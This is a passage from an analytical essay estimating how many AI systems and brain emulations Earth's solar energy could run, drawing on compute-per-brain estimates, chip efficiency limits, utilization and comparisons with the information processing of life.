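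Both are a manufacturer's best cases, and the average gain is likely to be much smaller. But independent figures also show a gain. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its eight-bit computing speed, which grew 2.6 times.

### One H100 per worker

A common rule of thumb is one H100-class chip per AI worker, or about 1 kW with overheads. The chip's 10^15 FLOP/s at sixteen bits happens to match Carlsmith's central estimate of the compute needed to match the human brain.

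One kilowatt is a reasonable estimate of the chip's power use. The 2025 average was 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent, including cooling. Newer racks use less power for the same eight-bit speed. Before cooling, a GB200 rack uses about 660 watts per H100-equivalent and a Rubin rack about 360.

One chip per worker is a less accurate estimate. If 480,000 H100-equivalents can do the work of 2.3 million continuous AIs, each AI needs about a fifth of a chip. The confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 3.6 chips, so one chip is within it, but towards the high, cautious end. 1 kW is a defensible round number for an AI that can do a person's entire job, including the parts AI can't do yet. For work that AI already does, it is probably about three times too high.

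*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses the supply of high-bandwidth memory to estimate how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027. The range for the most capable models is 33 to 171 million agents, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could support 1.9 billion agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run.

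Li and Bye's summary gives no power figure, but memory supply sets an upper limit. The IEA estimates that there is enough memory for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year, or 75 GW over three years. The upper limit is therefore 440 watts to 2.3 kilowatts for each of the most capable agents and 40 watts for each DeepSeek agent. The real figures should be lower, because factories made less than the maximum in 2025.

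### Brain emulation

A brain emulation is software that reproduces how a particular brain works, so it must copy the brain's structure as well as its abilities. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the levels of detail at which this might succeed. A spiking neural network represents each nerve cell as a simple unit that fires when its total input reaches a threshold. An electrophysiological model divides each cell into many small compartments and calculates the currents and voltages in each. A metabolome model adds the concentrations of chemicals inside the cell. Finer levels model proteins and eventually single molecules.

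The table puts their estimates beside the others. The last column assumes 6 × 10^12 eight-bit operations per joule and leaves out cooling.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for one AI | Power on a 2026 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, lowest mechanistic figure | 10^13 | 2 W |
| Digital worker in 2025, as peak chip speed | 4 × 10^14 | 70 W |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10^15 | 170 W |
| Carlsmith, highest mechanistic figure | 10^17 | 17 kW |
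| Spiking network | 10^18 | 170 kW |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 1.7 GW |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 1.7 TW |

A single emulation at the last level would use nearly half of the world's present electricity. The digital worker needs only 70 watts here, compared with 310 on the 2025 chips, because the hardware is more efficient and the worker is assumed to use it equally well. The values for Carlsmith's figures and the emulations assume perfect use of the chips. If a brain-like program reached only the 12% of peak speed that Epoch's figures imply for OpenAI, Carlsmith's central figure would take 1.4 kilowatts.

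The spiking network needs a thousand times more computing than Carlsmith's central figure, largely because it updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal arrives. For 10^15 synapses, that takes 10^18 operations a second. Carlsmith's mechanistic method counts only the moments when a signal arrives, which is once a second at most. Software that skipped synapses when they weren't receiving signals could close much of that gap.

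Nobody knows how detailed a brain emulation must be. Participants in the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap mostly expected to need a level of detail somewhere between spiking networks and the metabolome, which differ in the computing power they require by a factor of ten million. Successfully emulating one small, well-studied nervous system would be better evidence than a poll, because it would show how much detail can be left out before behaviour changes.

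Even 170 kW is too little for a spiking emulation on present hardware, because of the memory it needs. Storing 10^15 synapses at one byte each takes a thousand terabytes, and a GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. Storing one brain's synapses would therefore take about 75 racks and 9 megawatts, although fewer than three racks could do the arithmetic. Slower memory would use less power, and specialised chips could store the synapses beside the circuits that use them. Simulations of cells' electrical behaviour also often need 32 or 64 bits per number, so the table's eight-bit efficiencies make its power figures for the finer levels too low as well.

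### What could change the figure

Better algorithms have recently had the largest effect. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Price also depends on hardware costs and profit margins, but the IEA reports a similar fall in energy per task, tenfold a year. Two more years at the IEA's rate would cut the power needed to run an AI with the abilities of 2025 from 310 watts to about 3. That is well below the 20 watts a brain uses, but there is no reason to think that 20 watts is the minimum.

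However, users ask for better performance over time. AI agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to data Koparkar cites. A model that reasons longer can solve harder problems, so developers tend to use efficiency gains for longer reasoning or larger models. As a result, the power needed for a fixed ability can fall quickly while the power a leading agent uses hardly changes.

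Running an AI faster takes more energy per token, as well as more tokens per second. In Epoch's idealised model, a GB200 rack serving 870 users gives each of them about 770 tokens a second. Cutting the batch to 100 users raises this to 1,090, but the rack then produces only a sixth as many tokens in total. Each user therefore gets tokens 42% faster, but each token takes about six times as much energy. Faster memory and specialised chips reduce this energy penalty but don't eliminate it.

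Running AIs faster can still be worthwhile. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. They would do as much thinking as 50 million AIs at human speed, but would probably achieve more, because some problems consist of steps that depend on each other. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch that the difficulty of dividing research among millions of AIs and recombining their results could limit progress even after AI automates research.

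All these low figures depend on many AIs sharing one copy of a model's weights. If each AI learned by changing its weights, it would need its own copy. A GB200 rack's memory can hold about 26 copies of Kimi K2.6, so each AI would need 4.6 kilowatts, compared with about 140 watts when 870 users share a single copy. AIs that stored what they learned as text, or as small adjustments to shared weights, would avoid most of this extra power use.

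Training adds little to the computation each AI needs if enough copies share the trained model. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much computation as one digital worker would use in about 63,000 years at 5 × 10^13 operations a second. Divided among a million AIs, that is 23 days each. *Counting AGIs* quotes a similar point from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who expects the hardware that trains a model to be able to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

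Companies also train new models all the time and use even more computing for experiments. Epoch estimates that only about 44% of OpenAI's computing capacity went to running models. Dividing the rest among the digital workers would raise each one's share from 310 to about 710 watts. A mature civilisation that had stopped improving its models could do without the additional power.

### Counting workers and counting minds

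Epoch's digital workers are a unit of output, so one session of a model can count as ten workers if it is fast or a tenth of a worker if it is slow. Li and Bye instead define an agent as a single session that runs continuously, however much it gets done. The number of minds present could differ from either count.

The million copies in AI 2027 amount to 50 million workers when counted by output, but one million when counted by sessions. They could also count as a single AI, because every copy is the same model with the same weights. Output is the relevant measure for estimating how much labour AIs supply. Questions about the AIs' own welfare or moral rights require a count of minds, which depends on whether such systems have minds at all and what separates one from another. Unlike people, sessions can also start from a shared history, split into several, or stop for a month and resume.

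Emulations fit ordinary ideas of a person better, since each would have its own memories and synapses. But counting emulated people wouldn't measure how much work they do either. An emulation running at a tenth of human speed needs about a tenth of the computing, so if computer memory used little power, ten of them could run on the power one needs at full human speed, and together they would do one person's work.

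## The bounds worked out and compared with projected AI populations

Solar panels covering all of Earth's land could run about 3 to 36 trillion AIs on 2026 hardware, or roughly 300 to 4,400 for every person alive. The lower figure accounts for storage, power lines, cooling and idle circuits, which are left out of the higher one. Chips at the CMOS limit would multiply both figures by 200. Brain emulations need far more computation, and the same panels and 2026 hardware would run at most a few thousand of the most detailed kind.

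### Nine combinations of power and efficiency

Multiplying the three levels of solar power by the three levels of chip efficiency gives nine totals, in eight-bit FLOP/s:

| Solar power | Racks of 2026 (6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule) | CMOS limit (1.2 × 10^15) | Landauer limit (3 × 10^19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of land, 60 TW | 3.6 × 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^28 | 1.8 × 10^33 |
| All land, 6 PW | 3.6 × 10^28 | 7.2 × 10^30 | 1.8 × 10^35 |
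| Most of Earth's surface, 28 PW | 1.7 × 10^29 | 3.4 × 10^31 | 8.4 × 10^35 |

Even the smallest total is about 9,000 times the combined peak speed of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. At four bits, the totals in the all-land row rise to 6.6 × 10^28, 2.8 × 10^31 and 3.6 × 10^35. These higher totals would support more AIs only if the AIs work as well with four-bit numbers as with longer ones.

The values in the Landauer column are for operations that each erase ten bits. Scharf and Witkowski assume that a 32-bit operation erases about 32² bits, or roughly a thousand. By the same rule, an 8-bit operation would erase 64 bits, which would lower the values in the column about sixfold.

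They use their rule to find the limit for a Dyson structure, a set of collectors around the Sun that captures nearly all its light. At 90% efficiency and about 290 K, its computers could erase about 10^47 bits a second, enough for 10^44 operations a second at 32 bits. By the same rule, 28 PW on Earth would allow about 10^34 operations a second, ten billion times fewer.

### One total with the losses included

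The table multiplies the panels' output by the chips' peak speed, so it leaves out everything that happens in between. For panels on all land and the racks of 2026, the full calculation is:

after storage and transmission: 6 PW × 0.67 = 4 PW

after cooling and other overheads: 4 PW × 0.9 = 3.6 PW

peak speed: 3.6 × 10^15 W × 6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule = 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP/s

useful speed at 12% of peak: 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP/s

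That is about a fourteenth of the 3.6 × 10^28 in the table. It would take more than a trillion chips in 16 billion racks, or about two racks for every living person.

Low utilization causes the largest loss. The 12% figure for utilization, the share of peak speed that does useful work, comes from Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's daily computing. Epoch AI assumes a range of 5% to 30%, based partly on how efficiently two open models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, seem to run. Over that range, useful speed would be between 1.1 × 10^27 and 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP/s.

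*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assumes that commercial services use only half their capacity, because they need spare chips for busy periods. AIs that worked around the clock would need far fewer spare chips.

### From operations to populations

Dividing the all-land row by the computing that one AI needs gives the number of AIs. These populations leave out the losses:

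| FLOP/s for one AI | Racks of 2026 | CMOS limit | Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Carlsmith's lowest mechanistic figure) | 3.6 quadrillion | 720 quadrillion | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central figure) | 36 trillion | 7.2 quadrillion | 1.8 × 10^20 |
| 10^18 (spiking emulation) | 36 billion | 7.2 trillion | 180 quadrillion |
| 10^22 (electrophysiology) | 3.6 million | 720 million | 18 trillion |
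| 10^25 (metabolome) | 3,600 | 720,000 | 18 billion |

With the losses from the worked example included, the figures in the first column fall to about 2.6 trillion AIs at 10^15 FLOP/s, 2.6 billion spiking emulations, or 260 emulations at the metabolome level.

The median of the brain estimates that AI Impacts collected is also 10^18. If ordinary AIs each needed that much computation, all the land on Earth could power 36 billion of them, a little over four per person, instead of 36 trillion.

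Memory would reduce the number of emulations further. Storing one brain's synapses in the fast memory of today's racks takes about 9 megawatts, so 3.6 petawatts would support only 400 million spiking emulations, no matter how fast the chips were. Running billions of emulations would require memory that uses much less power.

### Checking the result against real power use

Dividing the power supply by the watts each AI uses avoids estimating the brain's computing speed. At a rule of thumb of 1 kW per AI, 6 PW would run 6 trillion AIs and 60 TW would run 60 billion.

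That is a sixth of the 36 trillion from the formula, for two reasons. The 1 kW figure is based on an H100, which performs about 2 × 10^12 eight-bit operations per joule including overheads, a third of the efficiency of a 2026 rack. It is also based on each AI using a whole chip, whose peak speed is 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, twice the 10^15 used in the formula. Together, these factors of three and two account for the whole gap.

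The digital workers of 2025 used about 310 watts each, including cooling. At that rate, the 4 PW left after storage and transmission would run 13 trillion of them, five times the 2.6 trillion from the formula with losses. The number is higher because each worker performed only 5 × 10^13 useful operations a second, a twentieth of Carlsmith's central figure, although its hardware was only about a quarter as efficient as a 2026 rack. If future AIs needed as little computing as those workers, the same power could run over 50 trillion of them on 2026 racks.

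The pseudonymous blogger caseymilkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that an H100 can do an hour of expert human work in half an hour, for tasks that AI can already do. At 1.5 kW per chip, that is 750 watts per AI, so 4 PW would run 5.3 trillion AIs. The estimate converts the prices that AI companies charge into chip time, so it overstates the power each AI needs if those prices include profit.

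Power per chip also depends on what the figure includes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts their total demand at over 10 GW. That is about 700 watts each, roughly the H100's own rating, so the 10 GW figure probably leaves out cooling and the rest of the data centre.

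The estimates based on real power use therefore range from 4 to 13 trillion AIs for all land. They agree fairly well, but they all assume AIs no more capable than today's.

### The power that imagined populations would need

The same calculation, run in reverse, gives the power a population would need. The table below assumes 10^15 FLOP/s for each AI and 10^18 FLOP/s for each emulation running at human speed. Panels on all land would deliver 4 PW after storage and transmission, and the land columns show the share of this power each population would use.

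| Population | Power, 2026 racks | Land | Power, CMOS limit | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million AIs at 10 times human speed | 83 GW | 0.002% | 0.4 GW | 0.00001% |
| 3.6 billion AIs, one per human worker | 0.6 TW | 0.015% | 3 GW | 0.00008% |
| 360 billion AIs, 100 per human worker | 60 TW | 1.5% | 0.3 TW | 0.008% |
| 1 trillion emulations at human speed | 170 PW | 42 times all land | 0.8 PW | 21% |
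| 1 trillion emulations at 1,000 times human speed | 170,000 PW | 42,000 times all land | 830 PW | 210 times all land |
| 1 quadrillion AIs | 170 PW | 42 times all land | 0.8 PW | 21% |

These figures assume that chips run at peak speed and need no cooling. If chips ran at 12% of peak speed and a tenth of the power went to overheads such as cooling, every power and area figure would be about nine times larger.

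**Millions of copies in a data centre.** Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects single computing clusters to run millions of AI copies by about 2027, and he compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, according to Fortune (2026). One million AIs at ten times human speed would need 1.7 GW on 2026 racks, about eight times the capacity of the average site in Epoch's satellite survey. Fifty million would need 83 GW, more than the combined capacity of the world's AI data centres in late 2026. If each needed only as much computing as a digital worker of 2025, the total would fall to 35 GW. Solar panels for either total would take up a trivial amount of land.

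*Jensen Huang just painted the most bold image of AI's future* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive imagines the company having 75,000 employees and 7.5 million AI agents in ten years. Each employee's 100 agents would use about 17 kW, seven times the world's current primary energy use per person. Huang was describing only Nvidia, but if all 3.6 billion workers worldwide had 100 agents each, the agents would need 60 TW, three times the world's current primary energy use. Solar panels to power them would cover 1.5% of land, or about 14% with realistic utilization and cooling.

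Doubling the world's workforce would take far less. Matching the world's 3.6 billion workers, at eight hours a day each, would take 1.2 billion AIs running continuously. At 310 watts each, they would use 370 GW, which solar panels covering an area the size of Montenegro could supply. By comparison, Epoch AI points out that the 7 million digital workers OpenAI could run in 2025 were too few to cause explosive economic growth, even if they could do any job.

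**Trillions of emulated people.** The economist Robin Hanson has described a future in which many billions, and perhaps trillions, of brain emulations live in a few dense cities on Earth. A trillion spiking emulations running at human speed on 2026 racks would need 170 PW, almost all the sunlight Earth intercepts. At the CMOS limit, they would need 0.8 PW, a fifth of what solar panels covering all land could deliver.

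But Hanson expects the typical emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a human, at a thousand times the cost. At that speed, even 10 billion emulations would need 8.3 PW at the CMOS limit, twice what all land could deliver. A trillion would need computers far more efficient than that limit allows, though at the Landauer limit 33 TW would be enough. Earth's sunlight could support the trillions he projects only if most of them run slowly, a brain needs much less than 10^18 FLOP/s, or computers become far more efficient than conventional chips can be.

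Hanson's cities would also be hard to cool. He imagines pipes bringing in iced water. If the water warmed by 50 °C, removing 0.8 PW would take about 4 million cubic metres a second, roughly three times the flow of all the world's rivers, so the cities would have to use seawater.

Shulman's quadrillion AIs need the same total computing as Hanson's trillion emulations at human speed, because each AI needs a thousandth as much as each emulation. On 2026 racks they would need 170 PW, so they depend on better chips. Shulman assumed 20 watts per mind, which requires about 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule if a mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s. That is eight times the efficiency of 2026 racks but well within the CMOS limit. Frank and Edwards's more cautious limit for conventional chips is about twenty times lower, but it would still allow a mind to run on 17 watts, close to Shulman's figure.

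Low utilization is the larger obstacle. With hardware running at 12% of peak, a quadrillion AIs at the CMOS limit would need 7.7 PW including cooling, nearly twice what solar panels covering all land could deliver. Panels on most of Earth's surface would deliver 19 PW, more than double the requirement.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman also estimated the value of the work that 50,000 AIs per person, the number he thinks Earth's energy could sustain, would do. At $100 an hour and 8,760 hours a year, each AI would do $876,000 worth of work a year, which he rounds to $1 million. Together, the 50,000 would do about $50 billion worth of work a year for each person. For eight billion people, even the unrounded figure comes to about three million times the world's present economic output. Wages for that kind of work would collapse long before output reached that level, so the figure is a measure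 of how much work the AIs could do, not of what anyone would earn from it.

### Which factor matters most

The range of each factor shows how much it could change the total:

| Factor | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, transmission and cooling | 60% survives | 100% survives | 1.7 |
| Utilization | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| Chip efficiency up to the CMOS limit | 6 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 200 |
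| Solar power | 60 TW | 28 PW | 470 |
| FLOP/s per AI, Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 |
| Chip efficiency up to the Landauer limit | 6 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^19 | 5 million |
| FLOP/s per brain, all estimates from AI Impacts | 3 × 10^13 | 10^25 | 300 billion |

The amount of computing one mind needs has by far the widest range. Some of that range comes from choosing what to count as a mind, which could be an AI that does a person's work or a chemical simulation of a person's brain. Solar power and chip efficiency also depend partly on how much land people choose to cover with panels and how far they choose to develop their technology.

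Even with those choices fixed, the computing needed per AI is still the most uncertain factor. Suppose panels cover all land, chips are at the CMOS limit, and the AIs only have to do a person's work. Ho and colleagues give their limit a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. If Carlsmith's range from 10^13 to 10^17 covers 90% of the possibilities, its standard deviation is 1.2. Reading Epoch's utilization range the same way gives 0.24. For independent factors, the squares add:

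0.7² + 1.2² + 0.24² = 0.49 + 1.44 + 0.06 ≈ 2.0

The computing needed per AI contributes 1.44 of the total variance of 2.0, or 72%. Chip efficiency contributes about a quarter and utilization only 3%. The standard deviation is the square root of 2.0, or 1.4 orders of magnitude, so the 90% range extends a factor of about 200 either side of the central estimate. With all losses included, the central estimate is 520 trillion AIs, and the range is about 3 trillion to 100 quadrillion. Carlsmith didn't present his mechanistic range as a 90% interval, and he allowed for requirements well above it, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

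Whether an AI needs 10^14 or 10^16 FLOP/s changes the population that sunlight could support by a factor of a hundred, whereas doubling the panels' efficiency would only double it.

### Comparing the totals with life

Living things also process information, by copying and reading DNA. Scharf and Witkowski use Landauer's minimum to limit how fast any such process can run:

operations per second ≤ (power × share available) ÷ (α × kT ln 2)

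Here α is the energy each operation uses, as a multiple of Landauer's minimum. The paper sets it at about ten, based on the energy a cell needs to add one amino acid to a protein. But that step takes about 3.2 × 10^-19 joules, which is 115 times the minimum for erasing one bit. Part of the difference is that choosing among twenty amino acids involves more than four bits. If all of the biosphere's 100 TW went to operations with an α of ten, life could perform at most 3.6 × 10^33 operations a second.

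One published estimate is far above that. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* multiplies all the DNA on Earth by a reading speed of 30 bases (DNA's "letters") a second, and gets a potential 10^39 operations a second. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how much DNA cells are reading at any time. The calculation also in effect assumes that every base has its own reading enzyme, although each enzyme covers dozens of bases.

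Scharf and Witkowski show that the energy supply rules out 10^39 operations per second. At 10^-19 joules per operation, that rate would take 10^20 watts, about a thousand times the sunlight that reaches the surface. The 10^-19 figure is meant to be ten times Landauer's minimum, which is actually about 3 × 10^-20 joules, but even at that lower energy the rate would take about 300 times the sunlight that reaches the surface.

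They then compare the power a cell would need to read its whole genome at once, about 10^-11 watts, with the power microbes actually use. The comparison suggests that cells read between a billionth and a ten-millionth of their DNA at any moment, which reduces the total to between 10^30 and 10^32 operations a second. They give the power for this as 100 GW to 1 TW, but 10^32 operations a second at 10^-19 joules each would take 10 TW, which is still within the biosphere's budget. A bigger weakness is that their power figures come from microbes in places with very little energy. Cells in a leaf or warm soil are much more active, so the true total could be higher.

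The astronomer Greg Laughlin counts only the copying of DNA when cells divide. In *the singularity* (2025), he starts from 10^18 grams of new living matter a year and assumes that each cell weighs a billionth of a gram. If every new cell requires copying a billion base pairs, and each pair takes ten bit operations, life performs 3 × 10^29 bit operations a second. His cell resembles a plant or animal cell, but bacteria would give a similar answer. They are about a thousand times lighter and have about 300 times less DNA, so a gram of bacteria contains roughly three times as much DNA as a gram of his cells.

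Laughlin estimated that the world's computers were equivalent to 30 million H100s, each performing 2 × 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second. At 100 bit operations for each of these, the total is 6 × 10^24 bit operations a second, or 1/50,000 of his figure for life. Without sparsity, an H100 is only half as fast. However, the stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If it tripled again in 2026, AI chips alone would match Laughlin's total even at the lower speed. If the stock then kept tripling every year, it would overtake his figure for life about ten years later.

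*Life's Energy and Information* cites Gorshkov's much higher estimate of 10^35 bits a second. He divided the energy captured by photosynthesis by about 10^-21 joules per bit, which assumes that all life's energy goes to computing at nearly the greatest possible efficiency. The paper also says that life computes a billion times more efficiently than supercomputers, but a comparison based on Gorshkov's number largely repeats his assumption about efficiency.

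Laughlin's estimate for life, 3 × 10^29, and Gorshkov's, 10^35, differ mainly because of what counts as an operation, as do estimates for the brain. The racks of 2026, powered by solar panels on all land, would perform about 8 × 10^29 bit operations a second, between two and three times as many as life by Laughlin's count. Even if the chips reached the CMOS limit, life would still perform nearly 600 times as many operations as they would by Gorshkov's count.
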